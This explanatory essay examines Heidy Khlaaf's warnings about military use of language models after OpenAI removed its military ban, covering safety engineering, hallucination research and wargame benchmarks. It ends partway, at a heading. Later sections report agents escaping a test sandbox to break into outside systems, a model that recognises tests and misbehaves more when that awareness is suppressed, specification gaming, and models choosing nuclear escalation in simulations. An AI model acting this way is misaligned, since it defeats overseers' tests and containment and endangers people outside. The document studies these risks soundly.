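# Heidy Khlaaf's warnings about military AI after OpenAI removed its ban on military use

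## What OpenAI changed in January 2024 and what Khlaaf said

On 10 January 2024, OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and removed the ban on using its models for "military and warfare" purposes. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had once worked for OpenAI, responded in the article that broke the news, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. Khlaaf argued that the models were too biased and inaccurate for war, and that using them there would probably add to civilian casualties. Khlaaf has continued to make that case, including when OpenAI and its rivals signed Pentagon contracts in 2025 and 2026.

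A usage policy is a contract term that lets a company restrict or close the account of a customer who breaks it, but it does not stop a model from answering. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that can be adapted to many tasks, and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Only seven developers, including OpenAI, explicitly banned weapons-related content. Klyman also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their rules, and noted that a developer might negotiate a separate contract with an arms maker. The wording of a policy is therefore good evidence of what a company has publicly committed to, but only weak evidence of what its customers do.

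### The old rule and the new one

Until 10 January OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the new version it told users not to "use our service to harm yourself or others", and gave developing or using weapons as an example. The Independent's *OpenAI* quoted another new sentence, in which the company offered customers "flexibility to use our services as you see fit" as long as they obeyed the law and harmed nobody.

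Most people read the old rule as barring all military customers, even an army's payroll office. The new rule restricts particular uses, so a soldier may use ChatGPT, but not to build a weapon or injure someone. It doesn't specifically prohibit many other military uses, such as intelligence analysis, planning and supply. When The Intercept asked whether the rule against harm covered all military use, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to say, replying only that the ban on weapons, injury, destruction of property and breaches of computer security applied to the military too.

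OpenAI first said it had changed the policy to make it more readable. Felix wrote that the company wanted "universal principles" that people could easily remember and apply, now that ordinary users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. In a later email, which The Intercept added to its article on 16 January, OpenAI said it also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The company told The Washington Times (2024) that it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the former rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it excluded work that OpenAI considered worthwhile. The company was helping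 with a DARPA contest for software that repairs security flaws automatically, and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans.

Only the national security explanation accounts for the deletion. Readability is a reason to rewrite a page, but the phrase "military and warfare" was already clear. To allow defensive cybersecurity work, OpenAI could have kept the ban and written an exception. Removing the ban permitted far more than the DARPA project needed. In the changelog of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the entry for 10 January 2024 still mentions clarity and service-specific guidance, but not the military.

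The ban that OpenAI removed in January 2024 was clear, but the company had never publicly committed to enforcing it against the Pentagon, and it is hard to say how much the ban had protected anyone. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for US forces and spy agencies, told a conference that he expected tools like ChatGPT to help predict things that human analysts had not thought of. When a reporter for The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) asked OpenAI how it would enforce its ban in such a case, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. In 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft. Gizmodo noted in its summary of that report that Microsoft offered the models to the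 government under Microsoft's own terms of service.

### Khlaaf's statement

Khlaaf's background is in engineering systems whose failure can kill people. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf has a doctorate from University College London in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. From late 2020 to mid-2021, Khlaaf was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI and worked on the risk assessment of Codex, a model that writes computer code. By January 2024 Khlaaf was an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, and later became chief AI scientist at AI Now, which studies AI policy. Khlaaf had left OpenAI two and a half years before the rule change, and the comment to The Intercept drew on published documents and gave no inside account of the decision.

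Khlaaf claimed that OpenAI knew the dangers of military use, that its new policy puts legality before safety, and that using language models in war will make operations biased and imprecise. These three claims need different kinds of evidence, and some are stronger than others.

As evidence of what OpenAI knew, Khlaaf cited a paper she wrote with OpenAI researchers. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI assessed the risks of Codex. The team first tested what the model could do, then listed the ways it might cause harm and graded each hazard by severity and probability. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4 (minor). Probability runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable), on a scale the team took from the Pentagon's standard for system safety. The two grades together determine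 what managers should do.

The first row of the paper's sample table describes a hypothetical case in which someone gives Codex a general description of an aerospace or weapons system and it successfully writes part of the software. Hostile states or political groups could then more easily build things that kill civilians and soldiers. Khlaaf and colleagues graded this risk 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Risks with that grade are acceptable on their scale after management review. They added that the risk might grow as the model advanced.

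The military hazard that people at OpenAI had described in the paper is different from the one Khlaaf raised in 2024. The paper covers models good enough to help build a weapon, whereas her statement was about models that perform badly enough to mislead the people using them. The paper does not analyze what could happen if an army relied on a language model to interpret intelligence or plan an attack. The team named "Defense and Security" as one of six sources of hazard, but the published findings have no section on it because, according to a footnote, there was no space for every hazard.

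Other parts of the paper come closer to the later warning. Khlaaf and colleagues graded biased output 2B, which means that operations should stop until someone fixes the problem. Before any safeguards, then, bias ranked as a more urgent risk than weapons. They also warned that programmers might trust the model too much and miss errors they would have caught by hand, which they called "falling asleep at the wheel". Both concerns are part of the 2024 argument, though the paper discusses them in the context of programming. The claim that "OpenAI is well aware" is fair if it means that the company's researchers had identified bias, over-reliance and a weapons risk. The paper does not establish that OpenAI had foreseen inaccurate models causing civilian deaths in military operations.

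"Legality over safety" is the reporter's paraphrase of Khlaaf's complaint. Khlaaf's own words were that the new policy "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law", whereas developing weapons and waging war are "lawful to various extents". Khlaaf is right about war, because removing the ban left no rule against lawful military uses that involved neither weapons nor direct injury. But the complaint is overstated when applied to weapons. OpenAI still banned developing them, lawful or not, and required uses to be harmless as well as lawful, a condition Khlaaf's comparison leaves out.

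Still, the legality of an operation is separate from its safety, which depends on how often the equipment fails and who gets hurt when it does. This distinction came to matter more than the 2024 wording suggested. When the Pentagon negotiated for ChatGPT two years later, it asked for "all lawful uses". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that this meant OpenAI could impose no restrictions of its own, whether for moral or technical reasons.

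### How strong is "can only"?

The claim about operations is the one with lives at stake, and it packs several steps into one sentence.

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of foundation model behind ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text to produce likely continuations of whatever a user types. Because a likely continuation isn't always true, the model sometimes produces a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in its sources, which engineers call a hallucination. An LLM's output can also be biased, meaning that it systematically favors or disfavors some group of people. In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues cited a study by Abubakar Abid, Maheen Farooqi and James Zou on persistent anti-Muslim bias in LLMs. Such bias would matter in a system that helps decide who is a threat.

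Few people in early 2024 would have disputed this part. The Pentagon's deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had said in November 2023 that most commercial AI systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles. But she drew a different conclusion from this, and according to The Washington Times, the department had by then found more than 180 cases where generative AI could be useful.

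Based on this observation, Khlaaf predicted that using LLMs "within military warfare can only lead to imprecise and biased operations", which are "likely to exacerbate harm and civilian casualties". Khlaaf presented the imprecision as certain and the casualties as probable.

Taken literally, "can only" rules out any use of an LLM in war that makes an operation more precise, or even leaves it as precise as before, so one counterexample would refute the claim. The claim also doesn't follow from the observation alone. It requires that a model's mistake reach someone who decides about force, typically through a decision support system, which is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information for that person. The person then has to miss the mistake. Because "exacerbate" is a comparison, the mistakes also have to do more damage than the ones people would have made without the software.

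Khlaaf gave no baseline for that comparison, and it could favor either side. Suppose a model misreads intelligence reports half as often as a tired analyst does. The model is the better choice for any single report. But if its speed leads the army to process and act on ten times as many reports, the army will make five times as many mistakes in total. Knowing the model's accuracy is not enough to decide whether the lower error rate or the larger number of mistakes matters more.

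It is easier to defend the weaker claim that, when a task bears closely on the use of force, known defects of this kind are reason enough to expect harm until someone shows otherwise. Khlaaf may well have meant this, and she was commenting to a reporter, not writing a technical paper. But by saying "can only", she asserted an outcome, while the weaker claim puts the burden of proof on the military and its suppliers.

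The scope of Khlaaf's warning is also unclear. She spoke of use "within military warfare" and did not distinguish a model that proposes targets from one that fills in purchase orders. Her prediction of civilian deaths is much more plausible for the first, because a hallucinated part number could delay a repair but is unlikely to kill a civilian.

### The other critics in the article

People other than Khlaaf argued that helping with military paperwork also contributes to warfare. The Intercept's reporter wrote that ChatGPT could not fly a drone or fire a missile but could help with "killing-adjacent tasks" such as writing code or processing procurement orders, and that all such help served an institution "whose main purpose is lethality". Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies military technology, argued that the new focus on weapons left OpenAI free to support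 the infrastructure around them. She called it "disingenuous" to contribute to a fighting system while claiming no part in its weapons, because a weapon works only as part of a larger arrangement of people, machines and command.

This objection is about responsibility, so it would stand even if the software never made a mistake. A sufficiently reliable system would answer Khlaaf's objection, which is about reliability. Suchman had also made a reliability argument in 2023, saying that ChatGPT's training data then ended in 2021 and that it was unclear how such a model could keep up with the chaotic, fast-changing conditions of war. In January 2024, Sarah Myers West, managing director of AI Now, noted that OpenAI had removed the words while AI systems were in use "in the targeting of civilians in Gaza", and questioned how the company would enforce such vague language.

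OpenAI has since made its rules more specific. Under the version in force since 20 November 2026, customers may not use its services to develop, procure or use weapons, and they need the company's approval for any national security purpose. That approval can extend to targeting-related uses, which OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* describes as "not categorically disallowed", though they call for heightened scrutiny and human judgment over the use of force. OpenAI also writes there that AI may help people who make such decisions to "act with greater precision" and "reduce error". If that is true of even one operation, "can only" is false. However, OpenAI offers no measurements in support, and concedes in the same document that human reviewers may defer to a system's output or lack the time to assess it.

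That concession concerns a step left out of Khlaaf's 2024 sentence, in which a person acts between the model's output and the strike. More recent accounts of Khlaaf's argument include this step. When Khlaaf discussed a report on military targeting on the news programme *Democracy Now!* in August 2026, the AI Now Institute summarised the subject as how algorithms lead to "faulty decision-making and, ultimately, civilian casualties".

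## The argument from safety engineering

If the military and its suppliers carry the burden of proof, there must be a standard for what counts as proof. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) look for that standard in the engineering of nuclear plants and aircraft. They argue that engineers worked out during the Cold War how to decide whether a dangerous system is safe enough, and that AI companies now use those engineers' terms for something much weaker. On this argument, a system that nobody has shown to be safe is unfit for use, even if it would have worked, so Khlaaf doesn't need to show that a model will fail.

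### From tolerable risk to a safety case

In safety engineering, a society first settles on a risk tolerance, the amount of harm it will accept from a technology in exchange for the benefits. Engineers turn that into a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone has to change the system or stop using it. The developer then writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system stays below the threshold in a stated use and setting.

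Khlaaf and Myers West trace the approach to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb on the Manhattan Project and later worked on commercial nuclear power. He thought President Truman was right to use the bomb. Starr separated the question of how likely an accident is, which engineers can answer, from the question of whether the public should accept that likelihood, which depends on the public's values. He held that in a democracy, the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. If experts also decided how much risk was acceptable, he saw that as a sign of autocracy.

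Starr did propose an upper bound on the risk from nuclear power, equal to the everyday risks that people normally accept, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. For a city of 500,000, the limit would be 50 deaths a year.

Starr also noticed that societies add up harm differently. One method is to total it, and another gives extra weight to how severely each person is harmed, so that disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. He found that democracies mix the two, while autocratic powers and military organizations rely heavily on the total. Khlaaf and Myers West see the American push for military AI as a shift toward the autocratic method.

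This is the weakest part of their argument. They themselves report that Starr found the same habit in military organizations generally, so it doesn't show that AI has changed anything. AI companies also haven't been alone in setting the tolerance for risk. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quotes this line. But engineers couldn't derive a threshold from it, because it sets no limit on acceptable risk.

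### What the numbers demand

Engineers often apply a threshold to equipment using Safety Integrity Levels (SILs), four grades that limit how often a safety function may fail when needed. A safety function is a part of the system meant to prevent accidents, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Suppose that without the valve, the tank would have a 1 in 20 chance of killing a given neighbor each year. Starr's bound allows 1 in 10,000, so the valve has to cut the risk by a factor of 500, which requires SIL 2.

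The table lists the four levels from Khlaaf and Myers West, with an added last column showing what each would mean over 10,000 demands.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Failures in 10,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 |
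| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |

A model that is right 99% of the time is on the border between the two lowest grades on this scale.

A developer who claims SIL 3 has to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 trials. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,750 trials in total. Showing a rate below 1 in 10, the limit for SIL 1, takes 29 trials without a failure.

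It is easy to run a model 3,000 times but much harder to make the trials representative, because they have to resemble real use and someone has to know the right answer to each one. To test a model that identifies military vehicles, a team would need thousands of correctly labeled images like those from the next war, in which the enemy will be trying to hide its vehicles. If the supplier updates the model, the old results may not apply.

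A more basic difficulty is that engineers created SILs for parts that prevent accidents, whereas a targeting recommendation can cause one. Khlaaf and Myers West offer the table as an example and don't work out a level for targeting, so anyone who wants to apply it to targeting has to work one out.

One way is to treat "do not recommend a civilian as a target" as the safety function. Each civilian whose data the system examines is a demand, and each civilian it wrongly recommends is a failure. This is a reasonable use of the idea, but the number of civilians wrongly recommended depends on how many the system examines as well as on its grade. A SIL 3 system that examines 10,000 civilians will wrongly recommend between 1 and 10 of them, and one that examines a million will wrongly recommend between 100 and 1,000. Engineers also use failure on demand mainly for equipment that rarely has to act,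 like the valve, and count dangerous failures per hour for equipment in constant use.

One lesson from the history of safety engineering is that "more reliable software is not necessarily safer", according to an opinion piece featuring the safety researcher Roel Dobbe and published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program. For example, a system that finds the right commander every time may find him at home with his family, where a strike could kill them too. Safety integrity levels (SILs) are still useful for showing the kind of evidence that other industries expect, but they can't determine whether a targeting system is acceptable.

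### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones while keeping the names. Their main examples come from frontier safety policies, the voluntary documents in which companies describe how they will test their most advanced models for severe risks. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the time METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

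Google DeepMind's policy refers to a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that this is backwards. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target someone else has already set. If the developer's own safety case produces the target, the developer is deciding how much risk is acceptable, which Starr said technologists should not do.

They also criticize "affirmative cases", in which a lab argues that its model will not autonomously try to undermine safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. The labs don't quantify these claims or define "catastrophe" or "undermine". Military buyers face the further problem that a model could satisfy both conditions and still mistake a hospital for a barracks.

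The charge doesn't fit everyone in AI safety. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) define a safety case as a report that gives an evidence-based argument that an AI system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it. This is almost exactly the traditional definition, which they credit to aviation and nuclear power. The complaint about vocabulary therefore applies to particular company documents, but the one about who decides what is "safe enough" applies much more widely.

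"Red-teaming" has changed meaning too. In computer security, it is a staged attack on an organization to test whether its staff detect it and respond. AI labs use the term for trying to get harmful output from a model and then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West think the closest engineering equivalent to the labs' practice is stress testing, in which engineers try unusual inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail. But unless the system has a stated use, a tester can't tell which failures would be dangerous.

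They make the same objection to general benchmarks, the standard tasks labs use to compare their models. Aviation authorities certify each aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, rather than certifying vehicles in general. In their view, a good score on puzzles doesn't show that a model can find targets. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to create a framework for evaluating foundation models, but according to Khlaaf and Myers West, it took the general "capabilities" approach and ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

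The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that traditional standards are inadequate for a model that people use in many high-stakes settings at once, so standards should depend on what the model can do. That is a good argument about a public chatbot, because nobody could write a safety case for everything its users might try. It is less convincing for a military purchase, where the buyer can say what the system is for. But the Pentagon's demand in 2026 for "all lawful uses" was so broad that no traditional safety case could cover it.

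### The human analyst

Khlaaf and Myers West reject the view, which they report some people hold, that average human performance should be the only threshold for AI that takes over human work. They exclude human performance from their analysis altogether, though defenders of military AI can reply that intelligence analysts make mistakes too.

Part of the reason is that safety concerns the harm a system does while doing its job, which is separate from how well it does the job. This distinction works for a nuclear power plant, which can generate plenty of electricity and still leak radiation, but it works badly for targeting, where identifying the wrong building is both poor performance and the hazard.

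They also make a better argument, which is that AI fails differently from humans and less predictably. Suppose that 100 analysts each misread one building in a hundred, and that a model has the same error rate. The analysts' mistakes will probably be scattered, but the model might misread every school with a fenced yard, and every copy of it would make that mistake at the same time. A single disaster with many deaths would then be much more likely, even though the average error rate is the same.

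That is a good reason not to rely on the human average alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring the comparison. If analysts wrongly identify 5 targets in 100 and a model wrongly identifies 2, a threshold of 1 would exclude the model, and the army would make 3 more mistakes per hundred than it would with the model. Anyone who cares about civilian deaths should consider this before enforcing the threshold. A better rule would require both an absolute limit on errors, including a limit on mass errors, and evidence that the model does less harm than the people it would replace.

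The refusal to compare AI with human performance also weakens Khlaaf's original warning that language models would "exacerbate" civilian casualties. Without that comparison, an argument can show that nobody has proved a system safe, but not that the system makes things worse.

### When the system's own aims are the hazard

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the objectives that people intend. Khlaaf and Myers West dismiss much of it as speculation about what a machine intends, which engineers can't verify. CNAS replies that a misaligned system, one that has learned the wrong objective, is a different problem from an unreliable one. Making an unreliable system more capable usually helps, but if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong things, greater capability may only make it better at finding them. Its errors are also more likely to compound, because they all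 come from the same wrong objective.

Misalignment can stay hidden during testing, too. In one experiment CNAS describes, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. If they had run 3,000 trials with the coin in its usual place, the agent might have passed every one and appeared to meet SIL 3.

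A traditional safety engineer could answer that those trials would have been unrepresentative. That is harder to argue when the system, unlike a valve, can tell that it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. CNAS acknowledges that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployed systems, and that critics have reasonably called some of the scenarios unrealistic. But the finding undermines the use of clean trials as proof, which Khlaaf's own method depends on.

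The dispute gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents from Meta and Anthropic also broke into outside systems in separate incidents, according to an article in Common Dreams.

Khlaaf blamed the engineering. In comments that the AI Now Institute collected, she told TIME that sandboxes, the closed environments where companies run such tests, are "notoriously insecure", and told NBC News that the problem came from giving the AI "a task with poor parameters". In September she told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this" before the agents reached Hugging Face's data. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, the legal scholar Klonick (2026) also rejected the idea that the AI had gone rogue, and warned that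 self-serving hype was leading regulators to the wrong fixes.

Others thought the agents' behavior was the main problem. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, called for treating the break-in as a "wake-up call to take loss of control seriously" (quoted in Fortune, 2026; speaker identified in Fortune China, 2026). He stressed that no human had intervened or intended the attack, and said that society still doesn't know how to build such agents safely.

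OpenAI's report partly supports each account. According to a summary by the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, the company blamed more capable agents, weak containment, and incentives that put finishing the task above respecting boundaries.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. What Khlaaf calls "a task with poor parameters" is close to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend. CNAS counts that as a form of misalignment. A hazard analysis could list an agent's tendency to overstep its limits as a hazard, and the sandbox as the safety function that failed. Khlaaf is probably right that a better sandbox would have prevented the break-in. But a sandbox is a much less complete solution for a military system in use because, as CNAS points out, an AI planner is more useful when it is connected to command systems, so the pressure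 to loosen restrictions grows as models improve.

### Who should check

The companies had failed to contain their own tests, whichever side is right. On 22 September 2026 Nature published Khlaaf's article *Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate*. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as high-risk industries from aviation to banking do. Two weeks earlier, she had told The Intercept that it was a conflict of interest for Pentagon contracts to rely on companies to report the risks of their own products.

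The article came a week after OpenAI said the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, as eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reported. Their record on voluntary promises was poor. In July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the largest were weakening key commitments while their models grew more powerful. It gave none of them higher than a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

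Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposed a compromise in which the industry would write binding safety rules under government oversight, as financial firms do. This arrangement could give the rules some force, but the companies would still draft them. It would fit Starr's division of labor only if the government first decided how much risk was acceptable.

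OpenAI says it also wants binding rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was pushing for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety regulation. Khlaaf could welcome mandatory rules, but she and Myers West criticize the capability-based approach. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue about AI risk in general that what regulators choose to measure affects which harms they address. Capability-based rules might require strict tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but no tests of how often it mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier.

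## What experiments show about models and their users

Researchers can test much of Khlaaf's 2024 warning outside of war by measuring how often models are wrong, whether their advice favors some countries or people over others, and whether users catch the mistakes. Khlaaf drew on published experiments of this kind in *Mind the Gap* (October 2024), a longer version of the case written with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. The three argue that militaries may have to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial AI models.

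### The case for separation

In 2024, policymakers mostly debated whether a model could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Khlaaf and colleagues argued that this distracted from intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), the military work of finding and identifying targets, where armies were already using AI. They acknowledged that their main example, Israel's targeting systems in Gaza, were not foundation models. Their examples of foundation models in this role were mostly sales pitches, such as a contractor's advertisement for software that writes targeting reports from public sources.

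President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that "almost no existing models" passed that threshold. Developers have since trained much larger models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The underlying objection still holds, because the amount of computing used to train a model doesn't show whether an army is using it to choose targets.

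Commercial models are trained on huge collections of text and images that include personal information about ordinary people. Outsiders can sometimes recover this information by questioning the model, and Khlaaf and colleagues say that no method reliably removes it. They conclude that the models have become "a link between commercial personal data and automated weapons' target lists", and that policymakers should consider keeping personal data out of training.

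There is better evidence that models contain personal data than that armies need them to contain it. In one example that Khlaaf and her co-authors give, a face-recognition service found web pages about a stranger, and a language model then worked out the person's name and job from those pages. The model was using information it had just been given, so removing personal data from its training data would have made little difference. It would also make little difference to an army that gives a model its own phone intercepts. It would do more to stop a foreign state from extracting personal data from the model.

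Their argument about traceability is stronger. Buyers of military and safety-critical equipment normally require traceability, a documented record of where every part of a system came from. Nobody can produce such a record for a model trained on much of the web and corrected by workers whom the buyer can't identify. Someone who plants text online or corrupts the workers' ratings may be able to change how the model behaves, and later safety training may not undo it.

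A military could reduce the risk of tampering by building its own model from data it controls. But Khlaaf and colleagues concede that such a model would still make mistakes, so this would not address the 2024 warning about accuracy. The Pentagon later signed contracts with commercial developers instead.

### Why models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best explanation of hallucination, tracing the problem to two stages of training. Three of the four researchers who wrote it worked at OpenAI.

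In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier job of judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a model's error rate when writing is at least roughly double its error rate when judging an even mix of true and false statements. A model that can only guess will misjudge half of them, so nearly everything it writes on the subject will be false. This happens with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

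Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing a date correctly. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing is worth 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" is worth zero. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

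Intelligence files are full of facts that resemble birthdays, such as who lives at an address or who owns a car. Giving the model the relevant file helps, but models can also contradict the text they are given. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three each time, although the correct answer is one.

Still, the proof applies to models after the first stage of training, so it doesn't show that a finished product must hallucinate. A model that always says "I don't know," for example, never does. If companies can reduce these errors by changing what they reward, the inaccuracy Khlaaf described in 2024 is a property of particular models rather than of the technology.

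Models have become far more capable since January 2024, when OpenAI's best model was a version of GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reported "significant progress" on hallucination by September 2025, but found that the latest models still hallucinated. No one could judge from a single error rate whether a model is accurate enough for war, because the same model may spell almost perfectly and be very bad at recalling people's birthdays. An army would need to know the model's error rate on the army's own task.

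### Tests of military tasks

Two public benchmarks from 2026 come closer to that. *ARMOR 2025* has 519 prompts based on the American military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. Its developers tested 21 models and reported "systematic failures", with large differences between models.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models what to do in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Some scenarios test whether a model will break the law of war, for example by placing a military target beside a protected building. The best commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but models small enough to run on a device in the field broke it in up to almost 70% of cases.

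Performance depended on conditions as well as model size. Models did much worse when Li and colleagues compressed them to fit on cheaper hardware or gave them only part of the intelligence. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering reduced the violations.

The choice of model makes a large difference, which is evidence against "can only". But armies might still use the worse models, because a unit that has lost its connection to a data center may have only a small, compressed model and incomplete information, the conditions that produced the worst results.

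Both benchmarks leave out a large part of targeting, which is identifying what is there. A model can correctly answer that a school may not be attacked and still fail to recognize one. Li and colleagues gave the models written descriptions of each situation, whereas an analyst often has to work it out from images and intercepted messages. They also used an AI model to reconcile conflicting historical accounts when they built the scenarios, although experts in military law then annotated each scenario.

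### Models in simulated crises

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker also warned that models could escalate a conflict by accident. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had published an early test of this in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). They had a language model play the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models, running the game ten times with each model in each of three starting situations.

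Every model escalated at the start, sometimes suddenly, even when nobody had attacked anyone. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in only about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions. But a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues called the study a proof of concept. The models it tested are now old, and the simulated countries had conflicting goals from the start. The most useful result is probably the difference that safety training made, because an army that adapts a model for its own purposes could weaken that training.

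Later researchers used real countries. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios and varied which country was asking for advice. The project was a collaboration between the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the Pentagon. When seven models from 2024 had to choose between using force and not using it, three recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but none did so for China, Russia or India. The pattern mostly held when the researchers kept only the scenarios that all five countries shared.

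So the models were biased in the sense that their advice depended on who was asking. It is harder to say whether the advice was wrong, because the scenarios have no correct answers and different countries may have good reasons to act differently. The study doesn't test for bias against groups of people, such as the anti-Muslim bias that Khlaaf cited in 2022.

The same two organizations tested newer models in August 2026. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each question to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, though it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

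All five answers matched on only 43% of the crisis questions. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that adds some randomness to the models' answers. But a planner who asks once would see one confidently worded recommendation, with no sign that asking again might produce a different one.

Payne (2026) got much more alarming results in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the game's random accidents escalated a lesser action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

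The 95% rate is per game and the 1.9% rate is per answer, so they can't be compared directly. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, or roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. Repetition therefore accounts for a good part of the gap. The rest presumably comes from the different models and from the game itself, which always produced a winner and sometimes included warnings to players that their opportunity might not come again.

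The effect of deadlines is more informative than the 95% figure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. The scenarios differed in story as well as deadline, so Payne couldn't completely separate the two effects. Even so, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 cautious. This is another case of unrepresentative trials, a problem that is harder to solve when nobody knows in advance which details of a situation will change the model's behavior.

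### The person who checks

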